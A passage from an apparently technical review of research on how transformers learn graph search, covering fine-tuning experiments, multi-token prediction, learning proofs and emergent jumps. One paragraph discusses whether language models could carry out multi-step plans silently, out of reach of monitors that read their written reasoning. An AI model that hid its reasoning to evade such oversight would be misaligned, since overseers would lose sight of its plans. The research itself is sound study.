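| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The small transformer learned to search at *m* = 3 from final answers alone, with no easier puzzles in its training data. This contradicts the strongest form of both earlier views. But it failed when each arm had one more node, and models thousands of times larger gained only one or two steps.

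The lenient threshold makes no difference to this table, because every success has a skill of at least 0.96 and no failure is above 0.08. Graph size doesn't explain the pattern either, because GPT-4o learned graphs with ten arms of five nodes (51 nodes in total) but not graphs with two arms of six nodes (13 in total).

A model's success near its limit seems to depend partly on luck. GPT-4o learned *m* = 5 with two, three, five and ten arms but not with four, while Qwen 3-32B learned it only with four and five. It is hard to see why four arms should be harder than five, so repeated runs might well move a model's limit by a step.

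The results for the language models are also weaker evidence about whether models discover search. GPT-4o could beat chance at *m* = 4 before any training on these graphs, so the 100 examples probably strengthened an ability it already had. Its earlier training text may have included easier path-finding problems. Only the small transformer started from random weights, so it is the only clean test of whether search is discovered without easier problems.

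### GPT-5.4 and the threshold

Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, so they tested it by prompting it to give only the answer. It reached *m* = 5 without examples and *m* = 7 with three solved examples, but failed at *m* = 8 with or without them. Its skill declined gradually, unlike that of the fine-tuned models, which dropped sharply. With examples, its average skill was 0.99 at *m* = 4, 0.82 at *m* = 5 and 0.63 at *m* = 6.

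The threshold does matter for GPT-5.4, because Xu and colleagues tested it on only 100 graphs per combination, which makes the criterion much harder to meet. At *m* = 6 and *k* = 10 without examples, its skill of 0.17 corresponds to 25 correct answers, one short of the 26 required. It also scored above the guessing rate at every other value of *k*. Converting its skill scores at *m* = 6 back to counts gives about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 for guessing. So GPT-5.4 almost certainly had some ability at six steps without examples, even though its official limit was five.

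Xu and colleagues tested a version from March 2026, and newer models may get past seven steps. The researchers still expect those models to have difficulty, because GPT-5.4 was far more capable than GPT-4o in general but managed only one more step when neither was given examples.

### Naming a neighbour, then choosing the right one

After the small transformer learned to name any neighbour of the centre, it either found the full procedure or memorised its training graphs. The loss on new graphs dropped sharply if it found the procedure, but began to rise if it memorised, while the loss on the training graphs kept falling.

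Long arms and large numbers of arms cause failures at different points in this sequence. Naming a neighbour of the centre takes no lookahead, however long the arms are. The network has to find the edges that touch the centre and spread its probability over the nodes at their other ends. More arms mean more edges to find, and this part of training generally took longer as *k* grew. With ten arms of three nodes, the small transformer's accuracy was about 6%, below the 10% it would have got by naming neighbours at random, so it had not learned which nodes were possible answers.

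Choosing the right neighbour takes more steps when the arm is longer. The network has to chain two lookups to get from the goal to the answer at *m* = 3, and three at *m* = 4. With up to five arms of four nodes, the small transformer scored almost exactly 1/*k*, so it had learned to find the neighbours but could not choose between them. The fine-tuned language models failed only in this way.

The toy calculation from the first section suggests why one more lookup could matter so much. If each lookup works one time in ten, adding another makes a working chain ten times rarer. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about candidate operations gives the same ratio if there are ten candidates. Neither calculation implies a fixed depth beyond which learning is impossible.

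Eight layers are more than enough for three lookups, so a lack of layers does not explain the failure at *m* = 4. Xu and colleagues also tried 16 and 32 layers, up to eight attention heads, and vectors four times as long. None of these networks learned *m* = 4, and some of the larger ones did worse at *m* = 3. They attribute the failure with ten arms to limited capacity, and Qwen 2.5-7B did learn ten-arm graphs at *m* = 3. But none of the enlarged small networks learned those graphs, so increasing the number of layers, the number of heads or the vector length one at a time is not enough.

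To see what the successful networks had learned, Xu and colleagues measured what share of the last token's attention to edges went to edges on the goal's arm. This share would be about 1/*k* in a network that didn't use the goal. With four or five arms, attention was on the goal in the early layers and moved back along its arm toward the centre in later layers, as it should in a backward search. With two arms, the share was 0.50, the same as an even spread. A network can solve a two-arm graph by following either arm and ruling it out if it doesn't end at the goal, so the even spread doesn't show which method the network used. The failed networks had no clear pattern. Attention weights are only indirect evidence, and Xu and colleagues did not alter them to see whether the answers changed.

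### Running a search that training could not find

A model that can't learn to search six steps may still be able to carry out such a search. For each model, Xu and colleagues took the version that had learned the longest arms, choosing the one with the most arms if there were several, and tested it on other arm lengths. The models remained nearly perfect on shorter arms. All the language models except Qwen 2.5-7B also beat chance on arms one node longer than those in their training data. Qwen 3-32B, trained only at *m* = 5, still beat chance at *m* = 8.

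Yet none of the models learned *m* = 6 when trained on it directly. They failed to discover the procedure, since a model trained at *m* = 5 can already execute part of what *m* = 6 requires. That model would start above chance at *m* = 6, so it would presumably get a useful signal from training there too. This supports the view that models learn search by learning easier cases first. Similarly, Abbe and colleagues' smallest network learned cycles of seven nodes only when the training data also included shorter cycles. Xu and colleagues therefore think that the mix of lookaheads in Saparov and colleagues' training data guided their networks to the procedure.

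Models are also limited in how well they can execute a search, and on longer arms some scored well below chance. Xu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by position in the graph and found that many were on the correct arm but too far from the centre. These made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. The model had apparently worked back from the goal along the correct arm and stopped too soon. Models that had only learned to name neighbours never made this mistake.

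These errors also help explain why search is hard to discover from final answers. A network that stops one lookup short at *m* = 4 outputs the second node of the correct arm, which counts as wrong, so it scores worse than if it had guessed among the neighbours. A network that has learned to guess therefore loses accuracy if it switches to an unfinished search, even if the search is correct so far. Training can still reward an unfinished search if the network keeps guessing and uses the search only to adjust its probabilities, but final answers provide little training signal for starting a search.

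Stronger models made a smaller share of these errors. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that larger models learn several strategies at once while smaller ones rely on one.

### Writing the search out, then removing the writing

If the difficulty lies in discovering the procedure, models that are shown it should succeed. Like Bachmann and Nagarajan, Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path from the goal back toward the centre, but in their version the path ended with the answer. The language models learned this in about 20 weight updates, even when the arms had 20 nodes. The small transformer learned most combinations of arm count and *m*, but failed with ten arms at *m* = 4 and *m* = 20, and with five arms at *m* = 6.

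They then tried to train the small transformer to do this written search internally. In the earlier graph with centre 7 and goal 8, the full written answer is 8, 1, 5. Training starts with that sequence, then shortens it to 1, 5, and finally to 5 alone. Each time the answer is shortened, the network has to do one more lookup internally, but it has already learned the rest of the procedure.

With two arms, this produced nearly perfect silent search at *m* = 4, 5 and 6. The same small network had failed at *m* = 4 when trained on final answers alone. Its success here shows that suitable weights existed and that ordinary training had not found them.

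With three or more arms, however, the method worked only at *m* = 3. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. That may be the cause, but the gradual training may also have failed, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two. On some larger graphs, accuracy fell to zero, which is worse than guessing, so the training had sometimes damaged what the network had already learned.

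Networks can also fail to find a solution available to them on a simpler task. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers to say whether a particular edge appeared in a list. This takes a single lookup, but the networks did not learn it from the final answer alone. They succeeded when the loss also covered a label on every edge stating whether it was the one in question. With these labels, a few thousand training examples were enough for most list sizes. Learning from final answers can therefore fail even when a task doesn't require combining several steps.

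### Whether the earlier failures fit

The small transformer's success at *m* = 3 does not contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan. They tested no arms that short, and they expected very short arms to be learnable because there would be few procedures to try. Their test of predicting the first node alone at *m* = 4 agrees with the new results. So does a larger test from 2024, in which Frydenlund trained networks on 2 million graphs with two to five arms, using 11 random seeds for each number of arms. None of the 44 runs learned to predict the first node.

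It is harder to explain why transformers trained to write out whole paths in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* did poorly even on graphs with a path length of 3. If that length includes the centre, as it does for Bachmann and Nagarajan, these graphs have *m* = 2, and a single lookup gives the answer. If the Clever Hans shortcut only uses up supervision, as Bachmann and Nagarajan hold, the first node should be as easy to learn here as when the model is trained to predict it alone. Either the shortcut also interferes in some other way when arms are short, or another difference between the set-ups is responsible. Training models on the same short graphs, with either the whole path or only the first node as the target, would show which explanation is right.

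### More graphs, and a different loss

The small transformer saw the same 100,000 graphs 500 times, so it may have memorised them before it could learn to search from a weak signal. A larger fixed set does not necessarily prevent memorisation. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* describes a network trained on 1 million examples to write out paths in graphs with five arms. It reached 97% accuracy on its training graphs but 20% on new ones, the same as guessing.

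*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* found that ordinary training also failed on fresh graphs, so preventing memorisation isn't enough either. Its networks had to write out whole paths, so the experiment doesn't exactly match Xu and colleagues', but the result makes it less likely that more data alone would raise the ceiling.

Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained a network to solve the task without adding shorter arms. They used a 12-layer transformer with causal attention and up to 50 million fresh graphs, keeping *m* and *k* fixed in each run. The network failed to learn the task when the loss covered only the path. When the loss also covered the text describing the graph, the network reached near-perfect accuracy in most of the settings they tried, including graphs with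 five arms at *m* = 4. It still did not learn to solve some larger graphs within the 50 million examples.

It is not obvious why predicting a randomly generated graph should help. Trainin and colleagues suggest that it forces the network to represent the graph's structure, but leave the details to further research. However, the text is partly predictable. The centre comes after the list of edges, and a network can identify it as the node with *k* outgoing edges. The goal comes next and must be one of the *k* nodes without an outgoing edge. Training can therefore reward a network for keeping a record of the edges before that record helps it choose an arm.

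This is the other possibility raised in the first section, that part of a search procedure can be useful for another purpose before the whole procedure works. Given this result, Frydenlund's claim that networks need smaller versions of the puzzle looks too strong, unless predicting the graph counts as one. The result also means that the ceiling at *m* = 4 applies to small transformers that learn only from the answer, not to every form of training on a single depth.

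Trainin and colleagues' transformers still improved in two jumps, separated by a long plateau. The researchers interpret the first jump as learning to follow single edges, and the second as learning to combine them into a search for the correct arm. Larger networks made the second jump earlier, but the plateau remained. Mamba, the recurrent network, learned more smoothly on the same task, so the shape of the learning curve depends partly on the type of network.

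### How far the depth ceiling reaches

Xu and colleagues chose path-star graphs because their symmetry prevents a network from succeeding with a rule of thumb, but this symmetry also removes the partial successes that might help a network learn. Theorem proving and programming often offer local clues about which step to take, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these clues could make longer strategies easier to discover. Frydenlund goes further and warns against using graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

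Xu and colleagues nevertheless draw a cautious conclusion for AI safety. Developers can monitor a language model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans, but only if the model has to write those plans down. If models can't discover long strategies that they carry out silently, they will need to write out their reasoning for complex tasks.

Qwen 3-32B could silently carry out longer searches than it could learn directly, and the small transformer could do the same after first learning to write out the steps. This weakens the reassurance, because other kinds of training can let models silently carry out searches that they don't discover from final answers alone.

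## Whether supervising more steps lets search form in stages

Xu and colleagues scored their small transformer on only one token per puzzle during training, and it did not learn to search arms of four nodes. Frydenlund used masking and ranking to make the task at each position more demanding, and the network could then learn longer arms. Other researchers have trained networks to predict several tokens at once, write out a search including its dead ends, or carry an unfinished search forward in their internal vectors. Several teams have also proved how the weights change under such training, which gives some idea of what forms first. To keep the mathematics manageable, they study much simpler networks than usual and often fix some of the weights in advance.

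### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction gives a network extra outputs. At each position, the first output predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. All the outputs share the same layers, and the loss is averaged over them. During training, the network is still given the correct earlier tokens. Afterwards, it generates answers with the first output alone, like an ordinary network.

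In the earlier path 7, 5, 1, 8, an ordinary network at the centre only has to predict the 5. A network with two outputs must also predict the 1, before the 5 appears in its input. It can't copy the 1, so it needs one backward lookup from the goal. This lookup lowers the loss even if the network can't yet find the 5. With arms of four nodes, the second output needs two backward lookups at the centre but only one at the next node, where the network could also follow two edges forward. One extra output therefore provides a training signal for both intermediate steps.

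*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* tested this on graphs with *k* = 2 and *m* = 4. Under ordinary training, a network with 16 million weights stayed at 50% accuracy, whatever the size of the training set. With two outputs and 500,000 training graphs, it reached 100%. The researchers also trained an eight-layer transformer on a million graphs with five arms of four nodes. With three outputs it solved all the new graphs, while ordinary training left it at chance. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* had reported that training with several outputs failed on graphs that apparently had the same shape, so its success probably depends on details such as the number of examples.

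Multi-token prediction also helped on tasks where the Clever Hans shortcut isn't the main obstacle. It outperformed ordinary training in most settings of the earlier tree-shaped task, where every node on the path has two branches. The researchers gave more weight to the results with limited data, because a large network with enough examples might memorise every possible puzzle of this size.

The largest gain came on 3-SAT, where the network had to find true-or-false values for seven variables that satisfied all 45 conditions. Accuracy was 10.4% with ordinary training, 28.2% with two outputs and 87.5% with seven, though four outputs did slightly worse than three. In Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, seven outputs raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

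### How the second output trains the first layer

The same paper offers a proof for the smallest path-star graph, with two arms of two nodes. One of its examples gives the network these ten tokens:

3, 7, 6, 0, 7, 2, 3, 6, 0, 3

The first eight are the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The last two are the goal (0) and the centre (3). The correct first node is 6.

A simplified two-layer transformer can find the node that leads to the goal. In layer 1, every position copies the token just before it. The last position therefore copies the goal, 0, and the 0 in the edge 6→0 copies the 6. In layer 2, the last position attends to the 0 in the edge list and retrieves the 6 stored there.

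Training could form this circuit in either of two orders, or fail to form it. The second output determines which happens because it reads layer 1 directly, bypassing layer 2. Its target is the token after next, which in this small graph is the goal, and the goal is always in the second-to-last position. Its loss therefore trains layer 1 to attend one position back, regardless of the state of layer 2. The researchers call this gradient decoupling.

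In the first stage of their proof, they train layer 1 on the second output's loss alone. The weight for looking one place back becomes larger than the others as soon as training starts, and it keeps growing. In the second stage, they freeze layer 1 and train layer 2 on the first output's loss, so layer 2 only has to learn to match the goal with its copy in the edge list. The network thus attends to the goal first and then learns to trace the edge backward, and each stage's loss falls from the start of that stage.

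Ordinary training has no such route. The loss on the 6 reaches layer 1 only through layer 2, which at first spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions. This pushes layer 1 to attend to positions where the answer might be. The answer can be almost anywhere in the edge list but never in the second-to-last position, which holds the goal. The gradient therefore weakens layer 1's tendency to attend one position back, which the circuit needs.

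The researchers think this is why ordinary training fails. But they calculate the gradient only at the start of training, when layer 2 is untrained, and a gradient that points the wrong way then may change direction later. Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer had no second output either, yet it learned to search arms of three nodes from the first node alone.

The circuit also solves only part of the task. After writing the 6, the network should write the 0, but layer 1 still fetches the goal and layer 2 still looks up the node before it, so the network writes 6 again. This error produces a large loss but almost no gradient, so training barely corrects it. This small model therefore learns only the hard token, the 6, whereas ordinary networks learn the other one first.

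A standard eight-layer transformer fits the proof in one respect. Just before writing the first node, the version with three outputs attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4, while the ordinarily trained version attended to the centre, in layers 7 and 8. These patterns come from fully trained networks, so they don't show which part formed first. The better evidence on order from an ordinary transformer is still Bachmann and Nagarajan's teacherless run, in which accuracy rose earlier for nodes closer to the goal.

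### Predicting the next internal state

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes training a network to predict its own next vector instead of further tokens. A small helper network takes the final-layer vector at one position and the correct next token, and predicts the final-layer vector at the next position. The loss measures how far the predicted vector is from the real one and how much the token probabilities produced from the two vectors differ. The helper can repeat this for several steps, and the main network doesn't need it after training.

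In the earlier graph, the helper receives the vector for the centre node, 7, and the correct next node, 5. It must predict a vector from which the network will output node 1. The helper has no access to the graph, so the vector for 7 must already contain what comes after 5. That vector could contain the same information about every arm, but storing only the arm that leads to the goal takes less room, which may be how the method encourages search.

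The researchers tested it on Bachmann and Nagarajan's original set-up, with its fixed training set and 100 possible node names. They compared it with the Belief State Transformer, an earlier method that needs a second transformer during training.

| Arms (*k*) | Nodes per arm (*m*) | Nodes in total | Next-latent prediction | Belief State Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 19 | Close to 100% | Solved |
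| 5 | 4 | 21 | Close to 100% | Solved |
| 7 | 6 | 43 | Close to 100% | Began to fail |

Multi-token prediction did not solve all three sizes. Earlier tests of the rival methods, which used only 50 node names and new graphs at every step, gave different results. Part of the method's advantage may therefore be that it learns more from a limited number of examples.

On Countdown, too, next-latent prediction had its largest advantage over multi-token prediction when both methods predicted only one step further ahead than usual. It then solved 54.8% of puzzles, compared with 39.2% for multi-token prediction and 33.1% for ordinary training. With eight steps, next-latent prediction solved 58.7% and multi-token prediction 57.3%. Most arithmetic errors were in the last equation, apparently because a network that had not planned how to reach the target could no longer do so by then, and wrote a false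 equation that ended in the right number.

The paper also proves that if a network predicts both the next token and the next vector perfectly, each vector must hold everything from the earlier text that matters for predicting the rest. On a path-star graph, perfect next-token prediction includes naming the right first node, so the theorem assumes the network can do this and doesn't explain how the ability develops during training.

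### Writing the path backward, then forward

A network that writes down each lookup doesn't have to chain them in a single pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in trees, where every node except the root has one incoming edge. The network receives the edges, the root and a goal at the end of a branch.

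In the easier task, the model writes the path from the goal back to the root, and one attention head in one layer is enough to do this. At each step, the head compares the current node with the lower end of every edge and retrieves the upper end of the matching edge. Yang and colleagues prove that training from zero weights finds this rule. The weights that match each node with itself keep growing, those that match it with other nodes stay small, and the loss falls toward zero.

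In the harder task, the network writes the path backward and then forward. It needs a second attention head to control a marker for the current stage. This head keeps the marker on "backward" while the network climbs the tree and switches it to "forward" at the root, where the first head begins to read the written path in reverse. Neither stage requires a choice between branches, and the forward stage only reuses nodes the network has already written.

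Yang and colleagues prove that both heads learn their roles together, starting from zero. Most of the weights they track move in one direction throughout, but one of the weights that let the stage marker influence the first head falls before it rises. Part of the final solution can therefore move away from its final value at first.

"Backward first" here describes the order of the written answer, which the training labels dictate. The proof doesn't show that a network would learn on its own to start from the goal, or that it masters the backward stage earlier in training. The learned rule also works on other trees. Yang and colleagues trained their simplified model on regular trees with two branches at every fork and tested it on 1,024 random trees with up to three branches at each fork, and the test loss also approached zero.

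### How two attention heads learn depth-first search

Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer transformer searches general directed graphs and writes out every move, including returns from dead ends. Its first layer copies information from each token to the next, so the token for each edge's second node also stores the first node, and the token for each node in the trace also stores the node the search came from.

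The second layer has two competing attention heads. The forward head adds *c*₁ points to each node that an edge from the current node leads to, then subtracts at least *c*₁ points from every node the trace has already visited. The backtracking head uses the moves into and out of the current node. A trip to a child and back cancels out, which leaves *c*₂ points for the node from which the search first arrived. Negative totals count as zero.

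Suppose the edges are 5→1, 1→2 and 1→3, and the trace so far is 5, 1, 2, 1. The search has just returned from node 2.

| Possible next node | Forward head | Backtracking head |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (visited) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (unvisited) | *c*₁ | 0 |
| 5 (where the search came from) | 0 | *c*₂ |

Since *c*₁ is larger than *c*₂, the network moves to node 3. When it returns, only node 5 has any points left, so it backtracks. The scores don't depend on the goal, which only determines when the search stops. For a single layer to do the same job on dense graphs of *N* nodes, the product of its number of heads, vector length and numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to *N*², compared with *N* log *N* for each layer of the two-layer version.

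Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and train only the matrices that decide where the two heads attend. They use a single graph, with its nodes renamed in every possible way. In this graph, a short chain leads to a node with several children, all dead ends. The trace visits each child in turn, returns each time, and then goes back up the chain, so exactly half of the trained moves are returns. In Saparov and colleagues' random graphs, by contrast, the long returns that networks found hard were rare.

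Ma and Sojoudi analyse gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Because all node names play the same role, the four trained matrices can be described by eight numbers. The pull toward children and the suppression of visited nodes both grow like 2 log *t*, where *t* is the training time, while the pull toward the previous node grows like log *t*. Each doubling of the training time adds about 1.4 to the first two and 0.7 to the third. The pull toward children therefore stays stronger than the pull toward the previous node, which the network needs in order to try new children before it turns back.

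This outcome depends on a small asymmetry in the starting values. In the matrices that need it, Ma and Sojoudi initially make each node match itself slightly more strongly than it matches other nodes. If all the entries start out equal, the gradient has no single value there, and under a common convention for choosing one, the backtracking head never switches on in exact arithmetic.

They checked the growth rates by training a simplified model of this kind on graphs of 16 nodes, and the measured rates were within about 2% of the predictions. They also tested the model's moves in 300 random graphs, including graphs with loops. The model soon chose correctly in almost every situation, but one kind of situation took about 500 times as long to learn. If the current node has an edge back to the node it came from, both heads add to that node's score, and an unvisited child needs a higher score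 than the combined total to be chosen. The weights involved grew steadily all that time, even though the model kept making the wrong move.

### Carrying several routes at once

A written trace commits the network to one branch at a time, because the network turns each output vector into a single token and reads that token back in. Networks that reason in continuous thoughts can avoid this by reading back the vector itself, which can represent several nodes at once.

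*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a two-layer transformer learns to use such vectors. The network receives a directed graph, a start node and two candidate nodes, and must output the candidate that can be reached from the start. Ideally, its first thought contains every node within one step of the start, its second thought every node within two steps, and so on. In that case, the network performs a breadth-first search and doesn't have to choose a branch until the end.

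To extend a thought by one step, the network attends to edges that start at nodes already in the thought and adds the nodes where those edges end. The index-matching logit, μ, measures the strength of this attention. At μ = 0, attention does not depend on whether an edge starts at a node in the thought. As μ increases, the network gives more weight to the nodes it can reach next, especially those with several edges leading into them.

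During training, the network sees only one correct path per puzzle and must name the next node on that path. Zhu and colleagues prove that μ then changes at a rate proportional to

*d** − *F*(μ)

Here *d** is the number of edges from the nodes reached so far into the correct next node. *F*(μ) is the average of the same count over all nodes, weighted by the network's probabilities. It rises with μ because a larger μ shifts probability toward nodes with more of these edges. So μ grows until *F*(μ) equals *d**, then stops. But if no node has more of these edges than the correct one, μ grows without limit.

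For example, a network working on a 20-node graph might have reached the start and its two neighbours, *a* and *b*. Node *x* has edges from both neighbours, node *y* has one from *b* only, and the correct path runs through *y*. According to the formula, μ stops growing at about 2.4, where the network assigns *x* about four times the probability of *y*. At μ = 10, it would assign *x* more than 300 times the probability. Training on this example penalises that much confidence in *x*, because the number of incoming edges doesn't show which branch leads to the goal.

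Zhu and colleagues argue that this limit keeps several routes under consideration. However, their proof uses a simplified form of attention in which any positive μ adds all the next nodes to the thought, and *x* gets twice the weight of *y* whatever the value of μ. The limit matters more in ordinary transformers, whose attention exaggerates differences between scores. Surprisingly, a loss that gives credit for all reachable nodes removes the limit, because it doesn't penalize a larger μ.

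Each training stage adds one thought, so the network always has a simpler version of the search to build on. It learns to pick the answer last, after it has learned to expand the search. To pick, it gives points to every node in the last thought and to both candidates, so only the reachable candidate gets points twice.

Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on a two-layer GPT-2-style transformer, which reached 96.2% accuracy. To estimate μ, they measured how much more strongly it attended to edges on the search frontier than to other edges. In the first stage, this difference rose steadily and levelled off after about 125 passes through the data. The second stage needed far fewer passes, and the same attention pattern appeared for third and fourth thoughts before the network had trained on any. When the researchers rewarded all reachable nodes instead, the difference kept rising, as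 the theory predicts. The two signals for the final answer rose together within about five passes and then levelled off, whereas the theory predicts that they grow indefinitely.

### Learning from a reward at the goal

All these networks learn from correct examples of at least some steps, but the agent in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* is trained only with a reward for reaching the goal. It searches a hidden tree in which each internal node has *k* children. At each step it can move down to a child or up to the parent, and it is then told whether the new node is internal, a dead end or the goal. An illegal move, such as taking the same branch twice, ends the attempt without a reward.

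The sparse reward is a limited obstacle because each partial improvement in search raises the agent's success rate. In a tree of depth 1 with *k* children, an agent that picks a child at random finds the goal one time in *k*. If it can also go back up from a dead end and pick a different child, it gets a second chance. On a path-star graph, however, a half-finished search may not improve the answer at all.

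The proof divides the early part of training on depth-1 trees into three phases:

1. The agent learns to go down at the root and up at a dead end. It can't yet tell which branches it has tried.
2. It becomes confident about these moves and begins to avoid branches it has tried, but still makes mistakes when its history is long.
3. It avoids tried branches reliably, and its success rate rises above 1 − 1/*k*.

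One attention head uses node labels to choose between moving up and down, and a second retrieves past moves and suppresses branches the agent has already tried. During these three phases, the second head spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole history. This works in a depth-1 tree because every downward move starts at the root. Later in the same stage, the head learns to pick out the moves made at the current node.

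The agent still can't reliably leave an internal node after trying all its children, so its success rate shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*^(*l* − 1) at depth *l*. It can't learn this step from depth-1 trees, because their only internal node is the root, and the goal is always among the root's children. The second stage uses depth-2 trees and trains only the weights that turn the memory of past moves into a choice. The suppression grows until it outweighs the agent's general preference for going down at internal nodes, so "up" is the best remaining move once the agent has tried all the children.

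In simulations with three branches per node, the researchers trained the simplified model for 1,000 updates on depth-1 trees, then 49,600 on depth-2 trees. To speed up the second stage, they trained one of the attention matrices that the proof keeps frozen, so the simulations don't follow the proof exactly. They also studied trees in which some branches are more likely to contain the goal. If the reward shrinks with every step, the best strategy is to try the likelier branches first, and the model learned to do this in simulations.

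### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs track different quantities, and each makes training easier in its own way:

| Training | What grows steadily | Training data | Starting point and fixed parts | Check in an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | Looking one place back, then matching the goal | One small graph shape with random names | Zero weights; layer 1 trains first, then stays frozen | Attention after training only |
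| Written path in a tree | Matching each node with itself | Regular two-way trees with random names | Zero weights; only the attention matrices train | None |
| Written depth-first search | Both heads, at different rates | One graph under all renamings | A small chosen bias; layer 1 fixed | None |
| Continuous thoughts | Attention to the next edges, usually up to a limit | Each graph under all renamings | μ = 0; layer 1 and earlier thoughts already correct | Attention throughout training |
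| Reward at the goal | Suppression of tried branches | Regular trees, all goals equally likely | Zero weights; most stay frozen in the second stage | None |

The symmetric data may be the least worrying of these simplifications. They let a few numbers represent whole matrices, which would be misleading if real training permanently broke the symmetry. Ma and Sojoudi tested this by training the full matrices on random batches of renamed graphs. The matrices moved far from the symmetric form early on but later returned almost exactly to it.

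The frozen and ready-made parts matter more for whether a network can learn search in small steps. Ma and Sojoudi, like Zhu and colleagues, assume a first layer that has already linked the two ends of each edge. Yang and colleagues supply each edge as a single unit, and the agent in the hidden tree doesn't read a list of edges. Frydenlund's experiments suggest that ordinary networks get stuck on reconstructing an arm from such a list within one pass. Trainin and colleagues' transformers appeared to learn to follow single edges well before they could combine them.

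The proofs show that a part of the search can grow smoothly once the parts it relies on are in place. Some also cover training two attention heads together from zero, but both heads are in a single layer, where neither needs the other's result as its input. The only calculation here for an untrained layer that depends on another untrained layer covers ordinary training on the smallest path-star graph, and there the first training update goes in the wrong direction.

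## Whether a sudden jump in performance is a sudden change inside the network

The proofs describe parts of a search that grow smoothly, but real networks often go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy within a small part of training. Both can be true, because researchers may track a score for the network's answers, the loss, or the internal mechanism that computes the answers, and any one of these can jump while another changes gradually.

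### How a score can create a jump

Suppose a network has to write a ten-step path and gets credit only if every step is right. Suppose also that each step has the same chance of being right, regardless of whether the others are right.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that the whole path is right | Average number of wrong steps | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.69 |
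| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

When the network gets nine steps in ten right, it has removed four fifths of its errors on single steps, but it still fails on about two paths in three. Someone who saw only the score for whole paths would miss most of the early progress, especially on a small test. When each step is right half the time, the network will probably not get a single path right in a test of 100 puzzles.

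Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a sudden jump in performance can come from how answers are scored. They examined reports of "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones suddenly have. On four-digit addition, for example, the larger GPT-3 models seemed to gain the ability abruptly when only fully correct answers counted. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved steadily with model size. With more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under two scores that give no credit for nearly correct answers.

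Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that every jump is an artefact. Their calculation assumes that the loss falls smoothly as models grow, so it can't explain a jump in the loss itself. Some jumps between models happen because the smaller model lacks the capacity for the task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Such a limit can't explain a jump during the training of a single network.

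The ten-step calculation doesn't apply to path-star graphs, because the errors there are not independent. With five arms of ten nodes, a network that relies on the Clever Hans shortcut has an average accuracy per step of 0.92. The calculation would give 43% of whole paths correct, but the network gets 20%, the same as its accuracy on the first node alone. The strict score misses no progress toward search in this case.

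Even a score for a single node can be misleading, because it usually counts only the network's most probable answer. Suppose the centre has three neighbours, and the network always gives the correct one a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each. Its accuracy is 100%, but its loss is 1.08, barely below the 1.10 it would get by guessing. A tiny change in the probabilities could therefore raise accuracy from chance to 100%.

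### Why a jump in the loss is harder to explain away

The loss has no such threshold, because it changes continuously with the probability the network gives to the correct answer. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the plateau near 1 was in the loss, so the choice of score did not create it.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found such jumps in ordinary language models. They used Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training, and tracked the probability of the correct next token in a few simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose steeply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing differed widely between random seeds, and some smaller models never learned the task.

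A sudden fall in the loss still doesn't prove that the mechanism changed suddenly. The earlier toy calculation, with three lookups in a row and three neighbours to choose from, shows why. The network gives the correct neighbour a probability of one third plus whatever a working chain of lookups adds:

| Reliability of each lookup | Chance that all three work | Probability of the correct neighbour | Loss |
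|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

If the lookups improved at a constant pace, the loss would look almost flat until they were about 30% reliable and then fall steeply. This is the argument Schaeffer and colleagues made about the tokens of an answer, applied to the steps of a computation. The network produces only one answer for the whole chain, so switching to a better score can't remove this effect, and researchers have to look inside the network instead.

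### Breadth-first search before the loss falls

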